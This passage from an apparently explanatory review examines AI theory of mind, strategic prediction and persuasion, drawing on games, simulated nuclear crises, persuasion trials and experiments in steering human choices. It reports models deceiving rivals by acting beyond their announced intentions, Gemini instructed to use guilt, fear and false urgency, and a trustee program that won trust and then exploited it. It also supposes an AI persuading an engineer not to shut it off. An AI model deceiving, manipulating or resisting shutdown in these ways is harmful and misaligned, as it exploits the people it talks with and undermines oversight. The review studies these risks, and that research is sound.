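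Small models still had this gap two years later. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what people knew 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time, a gap hidden by its overall score of 51.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and a score of 28.9% suggests a consistent mistake. The model probably expected people to act on what the reader of the story knew, even though it could state that they didn't know it.

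Much of the missing ability was easy to recover. When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama of the person's mental state before asking what she would do, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. Adjusting a small part of the model using a related question and its answer brought accuracy to 69.7%. Showing Llama a solved question from the same kind of story raised its accuracy on behavior to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another test, in which beliefs change over time, the best method raised Llama's overall accuracy only from 19.7% to 32.6%.

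All three models are small by current standards, so today's leading models may have closed much of this gap. The result still bears on whether poor applied theory of mind will keep a system from outmaneuvering people, because a one-line reminder more than doubled Llama's accuracy. A user can add such a line, or an agent program can add it automatically.

A model can predict an opponent's behavior correctly and still respond badly to it. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to it. Against the rock-lover in rock-paper-scissors, a model shows the literal kind if it expects rock and the functional kind if it plays paper. The best open models tested could predict well with suitable prompts, but struggled to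 adapt even to partners with extremely simple strategies. Such a model might be a useful adviser to the foreign minister, who can work out her own response, but a poor agent in her place. The MindGames persuasion task also requires a model to use what it infers to change someone's choice.

### Poker without a model of the players, Diplomacy with one

The strongest poker programs do not model their opponents' beliefs or behavior. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), started with the rules of no-limit Texas hold'em and no records of human play, and learned by playing against copies of itself. It first computed a general strategy for the whole game, then improved on that strategy during a hand by searching ahead from the current position.

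The search needed an assumption about how the other players would act beyond the point where Pluribus stopped looking ahead. Brown and Sandholm let each player choose among four ways of continuing: the general strategy itself, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A move had to work well against all of these. The four options represent a range of possible players rather than any particular one. Pluribus also didn't adjust to its opponents' habits as the games went on.

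In Brown and Sandholm's experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, a strong result (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). The mathematical guarantee that lets equilibrium play do without an opponent model covers only two-player games, and Pluribus faced five opponents. It may have won despite this because the rules of poker forbid players to team up, and alliances are the main thing that a strategy of this kind can't handle.

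In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. No agreement is binding, but the game consists largely of alliances because few attacks succeed without another player's support.

Learning from self-play was enough for poker but worked less well for Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train a program for versions of Diplomacy without messages. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it learned conventions that worked among its own copies but were incompatible with the way programs trained on human games played.

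*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes Cicero, a program with a built-in model of human players, developed by a team at Meta. Cicero first predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation, using records of human games. It then looked for better moves, with a penalty for straying too far from what people would plausibly do. After choosing its moves, it wrote messages that fit them, and other programs filtered out nonsense and messages likely to damage its position. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

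| | Pluribus | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Poker with six players | Diplomacy with seven players |
| Source of its strategy | Play against itself | Human games and planning |
| Assumption about others | They may follow any of several general styles | They play roughly as people do |
| Communication | None | Private messages |

Cicero seems to have won mostly by predicting players' moves rather than by persuading players to make them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its designers had also tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time, though it could later change its plans and attack an ally it had reassured. Prediction and manipulation were thus separate parts of this system,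 and the developers advanced prediction much further. They did this in a game with a few thousand possible orders by building a separate program for each job, whereas a general-purpose language model has no such separate parts.

### What language models expect of other players

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), Zelai Xu and colleagues studied a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to survive while the villagers argue about whom to eliminate. They found that language models favored certain actions because of patterns in their training text rather than because the actions were good, which made the models predictable. To correct this, they had the model propose several different actions and trained a second program, by trial and error, to choose among them. The combined agents beat earlier ones built on language models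 and reached human level in games with people. As with Pluribus, part of the improvement came from the agents becoming harder to exploit.

Poker tests of language models often measure something closer to Pluribus's skill than to Cicero's. *PokerBench* (2025), by Richard Zhuang and colleagues, compares a model's choices in 11,000 situations with those of a program that plays near equilibrium. GPT-4 did best of the models that had not been fine-tuned for poker, matching the program's choices about 54% of the time. A higher score would show that a model is hard to beat at poker, but not that it can model a particular opponent. A model that folded or raised to exploit a weak opponent might even score lower.

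In the word game Decrypto, a player has to model two others at once. An encoder and a decoder share four secret words. Each round, the encoder gives hints to help the decoder work out a sequence of these words, while an interceptor who doesn't know the words listens in. If the word is "bank", then "river" may be too obscure for the decoder, and "money" may give the secret away after a few rounds. Andrei Lupu and colleagues turned the game into a test in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025). Language models played worse than people and worse than simple programs that only measure how closely words are related. On related tests of perspective-taking, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did significantly worse than older models. So being better at mathematics or code had not automatically made those models better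 at keeping track of who knew what. Today's models are much stronger and may do better on these tests.

In the number-guessing game, the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so a model's guess reflects how rational it expects the other players to be. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), by Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues, repeated classic versions of the game with AI models and varied how the other players were described. The models adjusted their guesses to how sophisticated the others were said to be, as people do. But most of them guessed lower than human players had in the same settings, which is a mistake if the others are ordinary people. None of the models consistently chose 0 in the two-player version, where it can't lose because the lower number always wins.

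*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* gives some evidence of the opposite tendency. In 21 of the 28 models tested, guesses clearly depended on whether the opponents were people or AI systems, and these models treated people as less rational. The two results are compatible, because a model can expect people to reason less deeply than AI systems and still overestimate how deeply people reason.

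Ryan Liu and colleagues found a similar bias outside games. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2024), they asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take. The models predicted the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than people chose it. When the models had to infer what someone wanted from a choice, their answers closely matched those of human subjects, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Models learn about people from what people write, so they may have learned this assumption from the text.

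An AI that overestimates how well people reason would be worse at exploiting them, since exploitation depends on predicting mistakes. It would also be a worse adviser. If it told a minister that a neighboring country's leader would avoid sanctions because of their cost to his own steel users, the minister might be unprepared when the leader imposed them anyway. Correcting the overestimate would therefore make an AI better at both exploiting people and giving advice.

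### Prediction and deception in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a setting that combines prediction, planning and deceit. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

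On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, then predicted the rival's next action. Next, it announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing each other's announcement for that turn. They chose from 30 options, which ran from surrender through conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Payne gave each option a number to measure the results, but showed the models only the descriptions. The numbers included 0 for backing off to the starting line, 80 for a major conventional operation, 450 for limited nuclear use, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for carrying one out.

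| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the rival (points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual action minus prediction | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

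Claude predicted its rivals best and was also effective at misleading them. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which gave its rivals reason to trust it. But 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this record and still failed to adjust. In one game, GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch but attributed it to poor self-control, apparently without considering that it might be deliberate.

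Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, and nobody told the models to lie. But on every turn the models had to assess their rival's credibility, then choose a public statement and a private action, which made bluffing an obvious option. The results show that these models can deceive when a game's structure encourages it. They are weaker evidence of how often the models would deceive without that encouragement.

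The errors in prediction are hard to interpret for a similar reason. An error of 85 points is larger than the gap between standing still and a major conventional attack at the bottom of the scale, but smaller than the gap between a strategic threat and the "final nuclear warning" at 950 near the top. It would also help to know how well a simple rule, such as assuming that the rival repeats its last action, would have predicted the rival's actions. De Weerd and colleagues found that in simple contests, remembering what a rival did helped more than modeling what it thought.

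Predicting an opponent's moves from its past behavior worked poorly when games had a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. When the scenario set a final turn, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six games out of eight. Its rivals kept predicting the restraint they had seen. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

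A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a player's reputation can mislead an opponent without the player lying. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced an action of 350 points and took one of 80. On turn 19, it announced and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini, which could judge only from the earlier turns, predicted an all-out conventional attack. The game sometimes made an action more extreme by accident, and here it turned the campaign into full nuclear war. In another game with a deadline, Gemini considered that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up its reputation for restraint to exploit it.

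The game may have encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This probably made the models easier to predict than human leaders, who sometimes concede. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

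Payne's models predicted other models, and people could be harder or easier to predict. He cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models handled a crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national security experts did. Those models also could not account for meaningful differences between opponents. The models in Payne's games, however, formed distinct and largely accurate pictures of one another, describing GPT-5.2 as a bluffer and Gemini as erratic.

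Claude used this picture to decide when to go further than it had announced, though a foreign minister could use one like it to avoid a war. GPT-5.2 had underestimated its rivals throughout the games without deadlines, and it began to win because it became willing to escalate, not because it understood them better.

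## Persuasion experiments: whether changing minds depends on modeling them

In experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds mostly by making many factual claims quickly, while learning very little about them. Knowing what someone wants still seems to help a great deal when no general argument will work.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to separate persuading people from understanding them. They studied planning theory of mind, which means using an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change their behavior. False-belief tests don't measure this, since they only require a prediction about a character in a story.

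### A game of selective facts

In the game MindGames, a persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals. In one version, the proposals concern AI policy, and each raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things: safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a specific proposal. The target knows only five of the effects, has its own likes and dislikes, and initially prefers a different proposal.

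The persuader can't win by revealing everything, because a fully informed target would choose the third proposal. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target cares equally about safety, speed and trust. The target adds a point to a proposal's score for each of these it raises and subtracts a point for each it lowers.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What only the persuader knows | Score at the start | Score after the two right facts | Score after all the facts |
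|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises speed, no effect on trust | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target begins with C. If the persuader reveals that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, the target will switch to A. If the persuader also reveals what B does, the target will choose B. Revealing only that A raises speed isn't enough, because A and C would then tie and the target would stay with C. A target that disliked speed would need different facts to be persuaded.

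The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the revealed condition, but has to ask or guess in the hidden condition. A persuader that picks facts at random does best with six picks, and even then it wins only about 7.5% of the time. It has a 22% chance of avoiding both facts about B and, if it does, a 34% chance of including both useful facts. Moore and colleagues used a higher figure, 10%, as the benchmark for chance in the first experiment.

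### Persuading a bot and persuading people

They ran the game with three kinds of target. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65 | 22 |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| People with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66 | 35 |
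| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| People with their own preferences | Revealed | 94 | 54 |

The bot always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored every appeal except relevant facts. The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The human results came from 124 people who played in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown much the same pattern as o3. It won 78% of revealed games but did not do significantly better than the 10% benchmark in hidden ones.

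Against the bot, o3 was excellent when it could see the target's preferences and no better than chance when it couldn't. When those preferences were hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. In one published conversation, o3 spent three messages praising its proposal for speeding up AI and raising public trust before it asked whether the target liked either effect, and the target disliked both. o3 later insisted that the effects on safety were more than three times as large as the others, although the game didn't specify the size of any effect.

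People were much easier for o3 to persuade. In the second experiment, human targets played a role with assigned likes and dislikes, and earned a bonus for choices that fit them. o3 won about half of the hidden games, even though it averaged only 0.4 questions a game. Its lead over human persuaders in hidden games could be due to chance, but its lead in revealed games probably isn't.

Moore and colleagues then calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts from these conversations. In hidden games, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted to know or cared about. They could also switch to the persuader's proposal when two looked equally good, while the bot kept its first choice. Judged by the preferences they were playing, the human targets almost never chose worse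 than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Much of this persuasion therefore did them no harm.

In the third experiment, people acted on their own preferences, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. A persuader could now also try to change what the target cared about. In hidden games, o3 again asked few questions (0.6 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did.

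### What o3 lacked

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind. They think people have a causal model of the mind, in which beliefs and desires produce actions, while o3 relies on associations between certain kinds of message and successful persuasion. It might have learned that long, fact-filled answers tend to win approval, or repeat familiar arguments about a topic without fitting them to the listener.

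The paper acknowledges other explanations for o3's failure with the bot, including weak multi-step planning and a poor fit with a partner that never volunteers anything. It also divides the task into eliciting what the target thinks and computing which facts will change its choice. This division fits the results better than the broader claim that o3 lacks a model of other minds. The model was bad at asking the bot what it knew and wanted, but once it had that information, it won about three times as often as people did, which required working out how the bot would respond to different facts.

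That weakness offers little protection, because people can work around it. A company might already have the missing information in a customer's profile, and a programmer could make a system ask several questions before it argues. A one-line reminder likewise helped the small Llama model predict behavior. Much stronger models have appeared since o3, and they may ask better questions without help.

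The most striking figure, 94%, is weak evidence because it represents 17 wins in only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 65 of the 83 completed games in that condition because the target's first choice didn't match the survey. This probably exaggerated the benefit of knowing someone's preferences, since it removed the people whose preferences the survey had described badly. With a looser exclusion rule, the gain from 43% to 94% was no longer statistically significant, though o3's lead over people in revealed games still was. In the second experiment, which lost about half of its completed games for a similar reason, o3's gain from seeing the target's preferences could also be due to chance. The best evidence that knowing the target's preferences matters therefore comes from the first experiment, which had about 200 games in each condition but used a non-human target.

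### How much personal information adds

Larger trials have measured how much personal information helps in ordinary political argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. Some models also received information about the person. In the simplest version, this was the person's first rating and written reasons for it. In others, it included age, gender, party and similar details, and the researchers trained the models to use them.

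Personal information helped, but only a little. None of the methods added more than one point.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts listeners' reactions (open models) | 2.32 |
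| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The conversations behind these larger gains were all dense with information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One set of instructions told the model to draw out the person's views at length before arguing, which is close to what a persuader has to do in hidden games of MindGames. These instructions worked significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

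The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the inaccurate claims seem to have been a byproduct. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

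A smaller trial seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant they were debating, such as demographic details. When GPT-4 with these details and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4's lead over people was smaller without the details and could have been due to chance.

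But that comparison is between GPT-4 and people. Measuring what personal information adds requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 article reported a significant difference there too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in the calculation, described in *Author Correction*. Personal information raised the odds that a person would move toward GPT-4's side by an estimated 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal information, a small one or none.

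*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested written messages instead of conversations and found no benefit from tailoring GPT-4's arguments to readers' personal attributes. One possible reason is that the best case for a policy depends more on the policy than on the reader. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that their result didn't rule out a benefit from tailoring, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

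Differences between the tasks can explain why the target's preferences mattered so much to o3 in MindGames and so little in the political trials. In MindGames, the researchers varied what targets wanted and arranged the facts so that revealing the wrong ones would backfire. In an argument about taxes or hospitals, a strong case appeals to many people, and a weak point rarely drives anyone to the other side. The kind of information also differs, since knowing that a woman is 45 and votes Labour is much less informative than knowing exactly which facts she lacks and what she would do if she learned them. People also reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a profile may repeat much of what the persuader would hear anyway.

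### Quantity in place of understanding

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models moved opinions on British policies 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

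Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words a message almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to a debater's pace, with about 55 words a message and a 92-second wait before each reply, its lead vanished and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

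If the AI had won because it understood its listeners better, it should have kept some of its lead when messages were shorter. The length limit may also have left less room for tailored arguments, so the test doesn't rule out that understanding contributed. But people who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

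Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the number of claims might matter, including that a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to hit on the one that appeals to the listener. Suppose only one of 40 possible claims would sway a particular person. A persuader who knew her well could start with it. One who knew nothing about her and made 12 of the claims at random would include it 30% of the time, and one who made 37 would include it more than 90% of the time. Making many claims can therefore replace understanding the listener as long as the useless claims do no harm, but they did harm with the MindGames bot, and o3 failed.

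Listeners were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The effects extended beyond opinions to donations. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, which it could do without knowing anything about the donor.

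Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also couldn't detect an effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger, which few voters would choose to do. A single conversation may therefore do less in ordinary life than these figures suggest, though nobody yet knows what happens when people talk to a persuasive system every week.

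### Creating beliefs without talking

A system can also change what someone believes by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had the model give Sally a false belief rather than answer a question about her. The model did this by sending her out of the room before it moved the marble. In harder tasks, it had to give one character a belief about another's belief, or create several beliefs at once.

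The difference between generations of models was large. Of 440 tasks that called for a false belief, Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 209 and GPT-5 in 350, or about 80%. GPT-5 was the only one of the six models to beat the human participants, although its results depended more than theirs on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a military base.

These tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames because the model decided what every character saw, so it could work out what each one believed without asking. The characters also went wherever it sent them and never became suspicious, unlike a journalist or a regulator. GPT-5's success is therefore good evidence that a newer model can compute how its actions will change beliefs, but not evidence that it can find out what a guarded person thinks.

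Both people and models found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider an encouraging sign for safety. But some of the gap probably reflects difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive, since a true belief only requires that the character see what happened, while a false one also requires hiding something. The gap was already much smaller for GPT-5, so the result may not stay encouraging for long.

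### Tests for manipulation

The political trials measured persuasion of every kind, honest or not. AI companies also test specifically for manipulation, because they now treat it as a separate risk in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments and health supplements. The researchers asked people for their opinions and also gave them the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on an investment plan.

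Gemini had a hidden goal in two versions of the experiment. In the first, its instructions were to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. In the second, its instructions were not to deceive. The remaining participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to Gemini. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

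Gemini was not significantly more persuasive about public policy when it used these techniques more than three times as often, though both versions beat the cards on most measures. In conversations about investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. In conversations about health supplements, it reversed more opinions than the other version did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so a company that tested a model only in those two countries could misjudge its effects elsewhere.

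The number of manipulative replies a model gives is therefore a poor measure of its influence. It is also a poor measure of how well the model understands people, because an appeal to fear or a false deadline can work on a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, but could not separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument.

### Where understanding a person still matters

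The claim that theory of mind is the dangerous ability is weak when the aim is to persuade a large number of people. In the sanctions case, the larger neighbor might want a million of the smaller country's voters to turn against the disputed law. A system that wrote fluently and produced dozens of relevant claims in each conversation could achieve much of this with little idea of what any one voter believed. The developer could not prevent this by limiting the model's theory of mind. Mass persuasion also draws on abilities that people want for good reasons, such as finding relevant facts quickly, which research assistants and forecasting systems need to do. However, false claims tend to lower forecasters' scores, while they did little to make the persuaders less effective.

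The claim is stronger when the outcome depends on persuading one person. The neighbor's leader, or an engineer who can switch an AI system off, may have unusual aims, offer no information unless asked, and treat a weak argument as a reason for suspicion. Such a person resembles the MindGames bot more than a volunteer in a political trial, and giving the bot a large number of facts failed to persuade it. Moore and colleagues suspect that people may still be better than o3 at persuading careful listeners, but they have not tested this. The large trials also did not include anyone with as much at stake as the leader or the engineer.

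Even with the bot, giving o3 information about the target raised its score from 6% to 65% without changing its ability. Keeping a finance minister's private messages away from an AI system might therefore protect her from manipulation better than trying to build a system that understands people less well.

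## Experiments that use models of human behavior to steer or to help people

A record of someone's past choices can be as useful to a manipulator as that person's private messages. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in simple games. They then built a second program that used the predictions to push new players toward particular choices. Because they built the two parts separately, their experiments show roughly how much a developer has to add to turn a program that predicts people into one that manipulates them.

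### A predictor and a program that steers

In the simplest game, a player repeatedly chooses between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. Some choices bring a smiley face worth one cent, and the rest bring a sad face. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network to estimate each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They used records of 484 people who had played the game for an earlier study. The network was tiny, with at most ten units in its main layer.

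They then froze this predictor and trained the steering program against it. Before each round, the program decided which squares would give a reward, and it earned a point whenever the simulated player chose the target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't reward only the target. Training took at least 100,000 steps, far too many to run with real people, so they used the predictor instead.

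Finally, 157 new people played. The predictor now tracked each person's choices and passed a running summary to the steering program, which placed the next rewards. The players chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares offered the same number of rewards.

In simulated games, the program offered the target's rewards when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Some simulated players tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the program placed a reward behind the other square just after they left it.

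Most of this influence depended on an accurate model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering program against a standard learning algorithm instead of human records. This program got the simulated people to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the program trained on human data. With no influence, the rate would be 50%, so using the wrong model removed about two-thirds of the effect.

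Another game tested attention. Players had to press a key whenever a common symbol appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The steering program could change only the order of the symbols. It had a general model of how people's attention fades but received no information about the person playing. It moved more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The effect was small. The 139 people who played this version made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

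In the last game, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a predictor on data from 232 people who had faced random repayments, then used it to train two trustees, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

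The profit-seeking trustee, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair trustee differed from it only in the formula for its reward. It played 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the other trustees. If someone invested 10 units, it returned about 10 of the tripled 30, so both finished the round with about 20.

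The experiment therefore added a goal, a search for ways to reach it, and control over what people saw to a model of human behavior. The same additions turn a forecaster into a planner. Control may be the hardest of these to get outside a laboratory. The program decided every reward in the game, but a foreign government can influence only a small part of what a voter sees. A shopping app or a social media feed controls more of what its users see and also has long records of their choices.

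### Choosing messages by their predicted effect

A manipulator who only wants to find the most effective message needs to add even less. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen groups read different messages and answer the same questions, and the difference between their average answers is the message's effect. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would answer after reading each message. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They were also accurate for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

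*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found something similar when forecasting the results of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. People who could consult a GPT-4 chatbot also made better forecasts.

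Steve Bickley, an economics and finance researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 estimated the effects in the survey experiments to be about twice as large as they were. This error matters less to users who only need to know which message works best. Suppose three vaccination leaflets would raise the number of people who intend to get vaccinated by 4, 3 and 1 percentage points, and the model predicts 8, 6 and 2. A health ministry would choose the most effective leaflet but might print it even if the real benefit didn't justify the cost. A propagandist who had already decided to publish something would need only the ranking, which is correct.

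Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues warned about this kind of misuse and tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts that would reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such a post but still help someone find the most harmful one in an existing collection. He therefore argues that safeguards should also cover requests to rank or target harmful messages. That would be difficult, because a health ministry might send the same posts to the same model to learn which false claims it most needed to rebut.

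### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

The survey experiments only required predicting how groups would respond on average. A manipulator with one target, or an official preparing to meet one leader, needs a model of an individual, and models of individuals are much less accurate.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran one of the most thorough tests. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions, and they also completed surveys. A language model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as it thought each person would. Park and colleagues have since revised the study to use Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, with these results:

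| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from basic personal facts were about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. This may help explain why simple profiles helped AI persuaders so little in the political trials. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from basic facts and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

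The original version of the study is better known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

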